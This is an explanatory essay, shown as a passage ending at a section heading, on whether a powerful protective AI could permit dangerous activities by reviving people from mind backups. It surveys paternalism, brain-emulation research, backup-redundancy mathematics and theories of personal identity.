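# Mind Backups, Guaranteed Revival and the Freedom to Take Risks under a Protective AI

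## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Guaranteed revival is a proposal for how a very powerful artificial intelligence could protect people without running their lives. The AI would let people do things that might kill them. If they died, it would bring them back by repairing the body or rebuilding the person from a stored record of the mind. The proposal responds to a conflict any sufficiently capable guardian faces between keeping people from harm and leaving them free to choose dangerous activities. Nobody seems to have published a sustained defence of the whole argument. Its parts come from philosophy, economics, neuroscience and science fiction, with the fiction used for thought experiments, not as evidence about what will happen.

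### Why a protective AI faces a choice

A protective AI is one able and willing to prevent most serious harm to people. No such system exists, but the powers it would need would also let it stop people from doing dangerous things. A government that lets people climb mountains can partly excuse climbing deaths on the grounds that it can't station an officer at every cliff. A protective AI would not have that excuse, and would have to choose between allowing deaths it could have prevented and stopping people from climbing. This conflict between preventing harm and letting people choose dangerous activities is the safety-liberty tradeoff. In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, the novelist Roger Williams imagined one extreme, a machine forbidden to let anyone come to harm through its own inaction.

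Today's AI assistants face a mild form of the same conflict, mostly in deciding what to tell people and what to help them with. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude models should behave, leans towards liberty. If someone wants to take up a "legal but very dangerous activity", Claude may express concern but should respect that the decision belongs to that person. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI meant to support human flourishing, leaves open the harder question of when a system may resist what a person says they want for the sake of their longer-term good, and who has the standing to define that good.

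Philosophers use "paternalism" to mean interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good. Suber's *Paternalism* (1999) describes it as advancing people's interests, such as life and health, at the expense of their liberty. Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stricter definition, under which an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the actor believes it will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their good. An AI that closes a cliff without a climber's consent, only to keep the climber alive, is therefore acting paternalistically, but it would not be if it closed the cliff because loose rock might hit walkers below.

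Even people who accept some paternalism might let others climb the cliff. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would then let him cross if he still wanted to. A hard paternalist thinks that stopping him is sometimes permissible even when he knows. Soft paternalists would already let a well-informed adult climb without a rope, so they don't need stored minds to justify it. The revival proposal is for people drawn to the hard view, who find it unacceptable to stand by while someone dies a preventable death. It is meant to remove the death, so that nobody has to argue that liberty outweighs it.

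Protection can also harm people even when it keeps them safe. Robert Perske (1972), in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, described Stockholm youth clubs whose members with intellectual disabilities had to find their own way across the city, and Swedish workshops where workers with such disabilities ran heavy punch presses. He argued that withholding normal risks damages people's development and their sense of dignity, and that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". The idea has since spread beyond disability services. The Australian Department of Health's *A new Aged Care Act for the rights of older people* (2025) lists a right to "take personal risks", and *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) applies the dignity of risk to generative AI for people with cognitive impairment. However, Perske asked only for a "fair and prudent" share of ordinary risk, which would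 not include climbing a cliff without a rope.

### The climber who falls at three o'clock

Suppose someone wants to climb a high cliff alone and without a rope. Every midnight the AI makes a backup, a record of the climber's mind detailed enough to rebuild the person from it. At three in the afternoon, the climber is most of the way up and may fall. The AI has four possible responses.

The protective AI can prevent the climb by blocking the path or holding the climber back at the foot of the cliff. The climber stays unhurt, but misses the climb and does not get the final say on a matter that mainly concerns them.

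The AI can let the climb go ahead and act only if the climber slips, perhaps by sending a drone to catch them. The climber is unhurt and remembers the whole day. But a catch that never fails gives the same protection as a rope, and the climber chose to climb without one. If the climber has told the AI to keep away, catching them is arguably as paternalistic as forbidding the climb.

If the climber falls and their heart stops, the AI can revive them by repairing their original body and brain, without using a copy. Emergency teams do a modest version of this today when they restart a heart. This kind of revival requires a brain to repair, and what the climber remembers of the day depends on what survives in the tissue. The climber also still experiences the fall, the impact and any pain before losing consciousness.

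If the brain is beyond repair, the AI can instead restore the climber by making a living person from the midnight backup. Restoration works however bad the damage is, because it uses nothing from the body. But it does not bring back the gap, which is whatever the person lived through between the last backup and death. Here the gap is fifteen hours. The restored climber remembers the previous evening and then waking up somewhere else, but not the morning or the climb, which was the whole reason for taking the risk.

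Revival covers both repair and restoration. An AI capable of both would presumably try repair first and use restoration only for bodies it could not repair. The later the AI acts, the less it interferes with the climber's choice, but the more harm has already happened.

Unlike the other three responses, restoration can lead to branching, in which two or more people continue the same earlier person. This happens if an AI restores someone twice from the same record, or restores someone who is still alive. For example, the AI might wrongly conclude that the climber is dead, complete the restoration, and then find the original alive on a ledge with two broken legs. Both people would remember going to bed the night before. Branching can involve any number of people, because a stored record can be reused without limit.

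### Where the idea comes from

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the backup half of the proposal in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1976 essay that he revised in 1978. In the essay, a surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain, clump by clump, with a program that does the same work. The program can then be copied onto magnetic tape. If an accident destroys the person's machine, loading the tape into a blank computer restores the same person without the memories formed since the copy. Moravec wrote that frequent copies could make personal death "virtually meaningless". He also noted that two machines, or a thousand, could run the program at once, so the idea included both memory gaps and branching from early on.

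A decade later, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) suggested that knowing a recent tape exists might be "a comfort in danger", because a fatal accident would then destroy only what had changed since the copy was made. He admitted that the tape holds a slightly different person from the one in danger. The comfort also depends on his theory that a person is a pattern, which survives wherever a faithful copy of it does. He knew that others would call the copy a deluded impostor. In *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec (1989) added the practical condition that the copies should be numerous and widely dispersed.

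*A few notes on The Culture*, by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, gives the fullest early picture of a society with a guardian, which these essays lack. It is a background essay to his novels about a civilisation of some thirty trillion people who live alongside far more intelligent machines. Nothing in the Culture is compulsory, including staying alive. People's bodies can fully repair wounds that would kill an unaltered human. Most people live for about three and a half to four centuries and then die, because they think death gives shape to life. Others choose biological immortality, have their personalities transcribed into AIs, or go into Storage and wake in more interesting times.

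These practices are not quite the same as the climber's nightly backup. People use storage for a long sleep, and those whose personalities go into AIs are content to die because they feel that they will continue elsewhere. The Culture's treatment of violence is closer to the proposal. The Culture has manners instead of laws, and its worst crime is murder, which Banks defines as "irretrievable brain-death" (for an AI, total loss of personality). By that definition, killing someone whom medicine can revive does not count as murder. A murderer gets an offer of treatment and a slap-drone, a machine that follows the murderer for life to prevent another killing. The drone protects other people, and the essay describes no similar machine that follows reckless people for their own good. Banks shows that such an arrangement can be described without obvious contradiction, but fiction can do little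 more than that to support it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Sysop is a related idea, an imagined superintelligence that would administer the physical world somewhat as an operator runs a shared computer.

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines Shriya, a conscious AI person who pays for a backup once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident and returns a week later from a record five months old. Schwitzgebel suggests in passing that having a backup may be why she was so willing to jump, though his main subject is what death would come to mean for such beings. Machines can copy a mind like Shriya's exactly, which nobody can yet do with a human one.

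### The argument in premises

Put together from these parts, the argument for revival is short.

1. The case for forbidding a person a danger to themselves is that it may cause death or lasting injury.
2. Revival makes neither death nor injury lasting.
3. So where revival is available, no case remains for forbidding a person a danger to themselves.

The conclusion follows only if the first premise states the entire case for interfering, which is a strong claim. A fall is frightening and may hurt a great deal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists misery and painful emotional states, alongside death, among the ordinary grounds for paternalism. Some people also want to protect a person's character, or to forbid conduct simply because they think it wrong. The encyclopedia's example is dwarf tossing, a barroom contest in which the people thrown consent, are paid and wear helmets.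 Those who would ban it as degrading do not change their minds when it is made safer, so guaranteed revival would not answer their objection either.

The promise of revival does not make a choice any more voluntary. If a climber is drunk, badly misinformed about the rock, or in a depression that may lift next month, even a soft paternalist has a reason to step in for a while. The phrase "a danger to themselves" also leaves out harm to others, such as the walkers under the cliff or the child waiting at home, and few real dangers affect only one person.

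Guaranteed revival weakens one traditional argument for interfering with people's choices. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because a restriction now can preserve a person's freedom later. Death ends a person's freedom more completely than slavery does, so the same argument could justify closing a dangerous cliff to climbers. It no longer can if a climber who dies will be back the next day, still able to make every later choice.

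Someone who finds the first premise too strong can adopt a weaker one, that death and lasting injury are the weightiest reasons for forbidding a dangerous activity but not the only ones. Revival would then remove most of the case for interference, and the AI would have to weigh the remaining reasons activity by activity. Anthropic already asks Claude to weigh harms in roughly this way, since the factors it lists include how reversible a harm is and whether the person has consented to it. This version is easier to believe, but it no longer removes the tradeoff, and the AI could still forbid quite a lot. Both versions also assume that revival wouldn't change people's behaviour. If it made people more reckless, or took away whatever made the climb worth doing, they might be worse off even though the AI had kept its bargain.

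The second premise is harder to assess because it combines several claims. Restoration makes death temporary only if the restored person is the climber. If the person who wakes from the midnight record is someone new with the climber's memories, the climber's death is as permanent as any other. The AI may be unsure which is true, and the climber may disagree with it. Even if the restored person is the climber, they permanently lose fifteen hours of their life, which is a small loss, while Shriya loses five months.

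The premise also assumes that revival always works. If a fire destroyed the AI's records, or a record lacked the detail needed to rebuild the person, the fall at three o'clock would be an ordinary death. Even Moravec, who was as optimistic about this as anyone, said only that dispersed copies would make permanent death "highly unlikely", which is weaker than a guarantee.

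## Could revival ever be guaranteed?

Restoring the climber from the midnight backup could fail because the backup lacks something a person needs, or because no usable copy is left by the afternoon. Neuroscientists can partly judge whether a backup could ever hold enough to restore a person. Whether a copy will survive is mostly a matter of probability, and the odds are fairly good unless a single disaster could destroy every copy.

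### What a backup would have to record

Reviving the climber would take more than a convincing imitation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which matches what a brain does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the processes in the brain that cause that behaviour. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing. A backup therefore has to store whatever in the brain holds memories, and neuroscientists have not settled what that is.

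The leading view is that long-term memories lie mainly in which neurons connect to which and how strong those connections (synapses) are. Part of the evidence is that memories survive operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the heart stops and the brain's electrical activity ceases. *Structural brain preservation* (2024) cites these operations, along with avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold, as evidence that long-term memory and personality do not depend on continuous activity. Experimenters have also made animals recall a particular memory by stimulating a chosen set of neurons with light, and have erased memories and created false ones in similar ways.

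In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) stopped brain tissue much more completely. They took slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for forming memories, and replaced much of the water with antifreeze chemicals so that the tissue would turn to glass instead of ice. They then cooled the slices to −196 °C, at which molecules stop moving about. After rewarming, the neurons fired again and their synapses could still strengthen with use, which most neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. The team also tried this with whole brains, but only about one attempt in three gave usable tissue, and they tested that tissue in slices, which last 10 to 15 hours at most. They did not test whether any particular memory survived. Worms have kept learned behaviours after freezing and revival, which is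 some evidence that memories can survive. However, *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), co-written by one of the worm experimenters, notes that nobody has independently replicated the result and that the worm has only about 300 neurons.

None of this proves that a map of the connections would be enough to rebuild a brain, because the rewarmed tissue also kept everything else, including its proteins and the channels that control when neurons fire. Doubters think some of that other material may carry memories. In the cold, mature hippocampal neurons lose their dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where many synapses sit, and the spines return in the same places when the tissue warms up. Since people keep their memories through deep cooling, something besides the spines may be storing part of the information. Nobody has found a code for memory equivalent to the one that links three-letter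 sequences of DNA to parts of a protein.

### How likely scientists think it is

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths. This seems to imply that someone with advanced enough techniques could read even one specific memory from a static map of a whole brain, including its individual molecules, but only 46% agreed with that and 32% disagreed. The most common answer to what else might be needed was measurements of neural activity as it changes, followed by information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

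People who write about brain preservation often quote a figure of 40% from this survey, but it could refer to either of two questions. The median neuroscientist gave a 41% chance that an ideally preserved brain would keep enough information for someone to decode at least some long-term memories. The median was 40% for a much harder task, building an emulation that behaves as though it has the original animal's memories, using a map of that animal's brain and activity recordings from other members of its species. Neither figure is the chance that anyone will do either of these things. Answers to the decoding question clustered around 75% and around 10%, so the median represents neither group well.

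The median for emulation rose to 62% assuming researchers could also record from the same animal's brain cells before preserving the brain. An AI that had monitored the climber's brain for years could likewise combine its recordings with the map, but revival would still be far from guaranteed.

Doctors are more sceptical. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports a survey of 334 US physicians, who considered a patient whose brain had been preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with biopsies showing the structure intact down to the synapses. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that a significant amount of the information behind the patient's memory and personality was still there, so that revival might one day be technically possible. That estimate assumes very good preservation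 and doesn't account for whether anyone would ever develop the technology or use it on that patient. Only 28% of the physicians found it plausible that preservation could lead to revival, while 47% found it implausible.

Both surveys have weaknesses. About 8% of the neuroscientists who received an invitation took part, though the invitation did not mention brain preservation, which should have limited self-selection by enthusiasts. One of the three researchers behind both surveys works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the answer. ("Biostasis" means preserving people for a long time in the hope of reviving them.)

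People who work in biostasis have an even more obvious reason to be hopeful. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 of them, found through the researchers' own professional networks and a biostasis conference, and got 22 replies. The researchers acknowledge that practitioners are probably more optimistic than other scientists. Of the 21 respondents who chose a standard answer, 17 (81%) agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in connections between neurons. On average, respondents gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025, though they disagreed about whether an emulation would be the same person.

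Even this group thought that reversible preservation, which means freezing a whole body and later restoring it to lasting health, was decades away. Slightly more than half gave at least even odds of success with a laboratory animal by 2050. Half said they would not be 90% confident of it until after 2100, if ever. For humans, about four in five gave at least even odds of success by 2100, but only a minority gave those odds for the next 25 years.

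The neuroscientists' median dates for even odds of a whole brain emulation were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. These forecasts may be a poor guide to what a protective AI could do, because the respondents probably had human researchers in mind. Such an AI would be far better at research and could do decades of laboratory work quickly. But it could not recover information that a backup never captured, and the 40% figures mostly concern whether that information would be captured.

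### How far mapping and emulation have got

To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity, and a computer model that uses both. They have made the most progress on maps. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced a complete wiring map, or connectome, of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which took them and their collaborators a decade to produce. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain say mapping one is not yet possible.

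Researchers have mapped one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain in detail, about 0.2% of the whole. Princeton University (2025) reported that this piece contains more than half a billion connections, and that the team had also recorded the neurons' activity while the mouse watched video clips. Researchers rarely have both kinds of data from one animal, and can use them to learn how wiring produces activity. The largest comparable piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. A scientist who worked on the mouse map said in Zimmer (2025) that the human brain felt "outside the range of what is possible" for now.

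The cost of mapping brains has fallen a long way. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion. Much of the expense has come from people correcting the software's mistakes. E11 Bio (2024), which develops brain-mapping technology, put that work at more than 95% of the cost of mapping a mouse brain. Newer software makes far fewer errors, and checking small blocks of tissue now costs about as much as imaging them. A very capable AI could probably remove most of the remaining cost of correction.

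Storage is a large problem too, but it seems solvable. Images of a human brain detailed enough to trace its synapses would take up 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The best recent compression methods shrink such data by a factor of up to 128, which could reduce each backup to 16 to 22 million terabytes. An AI could save much more space by discarding the images once it had extracted the wiring, or by storing only what had changed since the night before. However, discarding the images is safe only if the AI knows which details don't matter.

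Turning a map into a working brain is harder. In March 2026, the chief executive of a startup called Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company had connected a model of about 140,000 simplified neurons, based on a real fly's wiring, to a virtual body that walked, groomed itself and ate. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay written soon afterwards, pointed out that the virtual body already had controllers trained to walk. The brain model only supplied commands such as go forward, turn or groom, and a short list of rules could have produced nearly the same video.

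Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) concedes much of this. It says that learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that the demonstration does not prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. A climber restored without the ability to learn would wake up with old memories but be unable to form new ones. The company also wants to emulate a full mouse brain within two years, a timeline that The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) called ambitious "to put it generously". The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, responded to the episode by calling for agreed standards for judging such claims. Without them, a protective AI would have no accepted test of whether a person's backup was good enough.

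Work on the human brain is at an earlier stage. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. It also reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Even if the plan succeeds, a model trained to predict brain data might be closer to the diary model than to an emulation.

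### Why a living brain is harder to scan than a dead one

Current methods for mapping synapses destroy the brain. Researchers fix the tissue with chemicals, remove the brain, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This is slow, but the fixed tissue does not change, so they can take as long as they need. The climber needs a method that collects comparable detail overnight, every night, without harming the brain.

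No instrument can yet record every neuron in a living human brain at once. Functional MRI can cover the whole brain but cannot pick out single neurons. Microscopes and implanted electrodes can detect single neurons, but only in part of the brain at a time. The record in mice is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. These instruments also measure activity, so even perfect coverage would not directly reveal every connection or molecule a backup might need. Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits will keep recording every neuron in a mammal's brain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They see mapping a dead mammal's brain as a hard engineering problem without the same limits.

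Heat would probably limit a nightly scan. German and colleagues note that brain tissue can permanently stop responding above 42 °C, only a few degrees warmer than normal, so the scan could not put much energy into the brain. A living brain also keeps changing during the scan. If the scan took several hours, the parts it covered first would be out of date by the end, and the backup might combine states that never existed together. An AI might get around these problems with microscopic machines placed among the neurons to record them continuously. The proposal has to assume that such machines can be built, because they are far beyond current neuroscience.

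Moravec's imagined patient avoided the difficulty by becoming a program before anyone made a tape. Someone today could in principle do the same by agreeing to one destructive scan and living afterwards as an emulation, which a computer could easily and reliably back up with an exact copy every night. But the scan would destroy the original brain, so the person would have to be confident, before taking any risks, that the emulation was still them.

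The AI could also wait until the climber had died and scan the dead brain, which is easier and would capture most of the day that the midnight backup missed. The last few minutes might still be lost, because short-term memory probably depends on activity that stops at death. The AI would also have to be quick. Future Timeline (2026) reported on a preprint in which a team associated with Nectome, a US brain preservation company, preserved whole pig brains well enough for researchers to trace their connections. According to the preprint, washing the blood out of the brain has to start within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest. A protective AI with a drone near the cliff could manage that, unless the fall had destroyed the brain.

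Nectome's chemicals also bind proteins together in a way that no current technology can undo, so a treated brain could be a source for restoration but could not be repaired. Repair needs tissue that still works. The NIH, the main US funder of medical research, described a system called BrainEx that pumps artificial blood through a pig's brain hours after death. Some cells kept working, but the researchers saw none of the higher-level activity that might go with awareness. Real deaths also happen in less controlled conditions than laboratory ones. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* discusses a man whose brain was short of oxygen for two days before he died and was not treated until three hours after his death. Samples of it had shrunk severely, although some synapses were still identifiable. Nightly backups would matter most for people like him, whose brains an AI reached too late, and for climbers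 whose brains were destroyed in a fall.

### How many copies would be enough

If the AI solves all of this and makes a perfect backup, it still has to avoid losing that backup. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, worked out how many copies that would take. In their model, each copy has the same chance, m, of being destroyed in a given period. The copies fail independently, and the owner quickly replaces any lost copy from a survivor. The chance of losing all N copies in the same period is m^N.

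If m is 1% a year, one copy has a 1 in 100 chance of disappearing each year, two have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both disappearing, and three have a 1 in a million chance. Over a thousand years, someone with three copies would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all three. Among eight billion people, about 8,000 a year would lose all three copies. With five copies each, fewer than one person a year would lose them all. Someone who lost every copy would die permanently only if they also died before the AI could make a new backup.

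A small yearly risk adds up over a very long time. With three copies, the chance of getting through a million years is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%. Over ten million years it falls to about 1 in 22,000. Any fixed number of copies is certain to be lost eventually, because the chance of surviving each year is the same number slightly below 1, and multiplying that number by itself endlessly shrinks the product towards zero.

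The answer is to keep adding copies, which Sandberg and Armstrong showed can happen very slowly. If N(t) is the number of copies in year t, the chance of surviving forever is

(1 − m^N(1)) × (1 − m^N(2)) × (1 − m^N(3)) × …

This product stays above zero if there is always at least one copy and the yearly risks, m^N(t), add up to a finite total. The total is finite if the number of copies grows fast enough with the logarithm of time. If N(t) is the logarithm of t to base a, the risk in year t is t raised to the power log_a(m). The total is finite when that power is below −1, which happens when a is greater than 1 and less than 1/m.

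If m is 1%, a must be below 100. Suppose the AI uses 10, so it adds one copy each time the backup becomes ten times as old. It starts with three copies, adds a fourth in year 10 and a fifth in year 100, and has nine by year one million. The total risk of losing every copy is 9 in a million over the first nine years, a tenth of that over the next 90 years, a tenth of that again over the following 900, and so on. The chance of ever losing every copy is then about 1 in 100,000, even over an infinite future. If the AI instead added a copy only each time the backup became a thousand times as old, the risks would add up without limit and eventual loss would be certain again.

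### Failures that strike every copy

All of this depends on the copies failing independently. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a case where a fraction r of the copies always survive or perish together, perhaps because they are in the same building, while the rest are independent. The chance of losing everything is then m^(1 + (1 − r)N). Ten copies, five of them in one building, protect a person about as well as six independent copies. The AI can make up for this modest loss with more copies.

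More copies do not help against a disaster that destroys all of them. Suppose that each copy still has a 1% chance of failing each year, but there is also a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of something that wipes out the lot:

| Copies | Yearly chance of losing all, if failures are independent | Yearly chance with the shared disaster added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 99 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5,000 |
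| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 10,000 |

Copies beyond the third add almost no protection. The numbers here are invented, but Sandberg and Armstrong expect the same pattern in real archives, where shared causes of loss soon matter far more than the chance of every copy failing independently. Some shared causes are external, such as an unstable star that all the copies orbit, or attackers, whom a large collection of minds might attract. Others are internal, such as a fault in the software meant to detect missing copies.

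Preserved people have already been lost in this way. In *Brain Freeze*, Song and Dever describe an early cryonics society whose stored bodies thawed after it folded. Biostasis practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues gave, on average, a 33% chance that organisational failure alone would prevent the revival of someone preserved now, and a 32% chance that human extinction would. If the organisational risk were spread evenly over a century, it would be about 1 in 250 each year, thousands of times the risk of losing three independent copies by chance. A powerful AI should be a better caretaker than a small cryonics company, but it would have to reduce the organisational risk by a very large factor before random losses were worth worrying about.

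The AI is probably the most important shared cause of failure. If one system makes, checks and stores the backups and carries out every restoration, anything that disables that system or changes its goals threatens everyone's backups, however widely they are scattered. Sandberg and Armstrong recommend several independent systems for managing copies, each able to replace the others when they fail. Here, that would mean several protective AIs with separate archives and preferably different designs, since identical systems could share a bug. This would make the revival promise much more reliable, but people would have to trust several very powerful systems instead of one.

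If the midnight scan misses something that memory depends on, even a thousand perfect copies will all be missing it. The neuroscientists' doubts are therefore a much bigger problem for the proposal than the chance of losing data. Computer users can check a backup by restoring it, but a full test of the climber's backup would create a second climber while the first was still alive. The AI could test its methods on animals and on people who had already died, and confidence would grow as restored people remembered their lives, but the first people to rely on the promise would have much weaker evidence than those who came later.

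Shared disasters are also likely to come when people most need their backups. A fall from a cliff doesn't affect the archive, so the climber faces only the small chance that every copy happens to be unusable that day. A war or a large asteroid impact could kill millions of people and destroy the archives in the same week. The AI could reduce that danger by keeping copies far from Earth, but Sandberg and Armstrong point out that even if copies were spread across the universe, the matter storing them would eventually decay.

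## Is the restored person the one who died?

Suppose the AI can do everything proposed. The fall destroys the climber's brain, and the next morning someone wakes up with the climber's face, habits and memories of the evening before the fall. This person feels certain of being the climber, but so would a newly made duplicate with the same memories, so an interview can't settle whether the climber has survived. The answer depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers have argued about since John Locke in the seventeenth century. The climber would survive repair on almost every theory they have proposed, but they disagree sharply about whether the climber would survive restoration.

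"The same person" can mean someone exactly alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity, or one and the same individual, which they call numerical identity. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. An AI could check how closely the restored person resembles the climber, but the climber presumably wants to know whether the two are numerically identical.

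The AI might restore the climber with a new body and brain or as a computer program. The first method resembles the philosophers' teletransporter, a machine that records a traveller's body, destroys it and builds a duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. A duplicate made of living cells would presumably be conscious. A program might not be; some philosophers hold that only biological systems can have experiences. Chalmers thinks a good enough program would be conscious. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do exactly the same job, so that the person's behaviour never changes. Consciousness might vanish at one particular neuron, fade while the person insists that nothing is different, or stay throughout, and he finds the first two very hard to believe. Even if he is right, the conscious program could still be someone other than the climber.

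### What it takes to survive

Most philosophers who have written about this since the early twentieth century think that survival depends on some kind of psychological continuity. The simplest version is that a person is whoever had the experiences they now remember. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives a counterexample in which a student pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer, she remembers paying it. As an old woman, she remembers her law career but nothing of her youth. By the memory test, the old woman is the lawyer and the lawyer is the student, but the old woman is not the student, which is impossible. Modern versions therefore rely on chains of cause and effect between mental states of every kind, including beliefs that last through dreamless sleep.

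A chain of this sort links the restored climber to the climber at midnight, whose beliefs and plans the record preserved. Psychological theorists disagree about whether a record is the right sort of link. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, distinguishes a wide view, on which any causal connection is enough, from a narrow view, on which the connection must run through a continuing brain. The climber survives both repair and restoration on the wide view, but only repair on the narrow view, which Weber considers the closest to a standard view.

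In *From Carbon to Silicon*, Taveira (2025) argues that a person can survive by being copied, using a choice similar to the climber's. Doctors offer someone dying after a car crash two procedures. They can scan the patient's brain and run the mind on a supercomputer that controls a new body, or attempt a dangerous transplant of the brain into a new body. Taveira would choose the scan because it preserves the functional and psychological continuity that, on this account, makes someone the same person. But a successful transplant would also preserve that continuity, and it would satisfy people who think a person survives only if their brain does. A patient unsure which theory is true would therefore have a reason to prefer the transplant, unless it was much more likely to fail.

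The biological view holds that people are animals and survive as long as the living organism does. Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, argues that nobody can send a dog or a shoe by telegraph, because a material thing can replace all its matter gradually but not all at once. Restoration transfers only information, so the climber's body stays at the foot of the cliff and, on this view, the person who wakes up has existed for only a few minutes.

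Repair is different because the same animal recovers, even if its heart and brain stopped for a while. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, notes that hundreds of people have led full lives after deep-cooling operations that stopped their brain activity, and nobody treats them as replacements for patients who died in surgery. It would be hard to defend the theory that a person survives only while their brain stays active.

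One argument for the biological view is that wherever there is a human person, there is an animal with a working brain. If the climber were something other than that animal, two beings would think each of the climber's thoughts, and neither could tell which one it was. The most common objection concerns brain transplants. If surgeons moved the climber's living brain into a new body, most people would expect the climber to go with it, but on the biological view the climber stays behind with an empty skull. Supporters generally admit this is awkward but think other considerations outweigh it.

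Olson also has an argument that does not depend on people being animals. Suppose two societies devoted to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein each have a scan of his brain from shortly before his death. The British society wants to question a replica, because its members think the real Wittgenstein has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants to bring back the man himself to attract tourists. Both would have to do the same thing with the scan. If the Austrians' method works, there is no difference between bringing someone back and making a replica, and Olson thinks there must be one. The same problem arises with the midnight backup, because the AI would use the same procedure to restore the climber as to make a replica.

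Someone who thinks a person is a pattern, as Moravec did, can accept this result. Two printed volumes are both *Moby-Dick*, and neither is a mere replica of the novel. Olson replies that such a pattern is abstract, like a number, and cannot change, wake up or feel pain, all of which people do. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues more modestly that uploading preserves the type, as a reprint preserves a novel, but not the token, which is the individual copy. He thinks keeping the type may be worth losing the token. This leaves open whether the climber should agree, and *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people who accept a pattern view have to explain why anyone should want to survive in that way.

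The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a reason to distrust first reactions to all these cases. In "The Self and the Future" (1970), he imagined a machine that will swap the memories and characters of two people, A and B. Beforehand, A has to say which body should later receive a large sum of money and which should be tortured. If A is selfish, it seems sensible to choose torture for A's old body, because A will apparently have left it.

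Williams then retold part of the story. Someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that he will first erase your memories, then change your character, then give you false memories, and finally make these match the memories of another living person. None of this is comforting. But this is what happens to A's body in the first version, where A seemed to have escaped. The second version gives the biological view some support, since the fear seems to follow the body. It also suggests that people's reactions depend heavily on how the story is told, so neither reaction is strong evidence by itself.

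Other philosophers think that neither minds nor bodies determine whether someone is the same person. Richard Swinburne holds that people have immaterial souls. Others hold that identity is a further fact, for which memories and bodies are good evidence but no guarantee. On these views, repair probably brings the climber back, since people normally survive being unconscious. Restoration does so only if the soul, or whatever the further fact consists in, goes with the record, and an AI would have no way to check whether it did.

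*Should You Upload Your Mind?* (Gäb, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a soul. Gäb cares whether any future experiences will be his, which he calls "mineness". He argues that if engineers linked two brains so that one person saw and felt everything the other did, each would still have their own experience. Nobody knows what makes an experience one person's and not another's, so nobody knows whether mineness would carry over to an uploaded mind. Gäb still thinks a dying person should probably upload, because they have nothing to lose. His argument supports restoring the climber after the fall, but it is a much weaker reason to start the climb, because a healthy person has a whole life to lose.

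### Why should it matter whether the climber is still alive?

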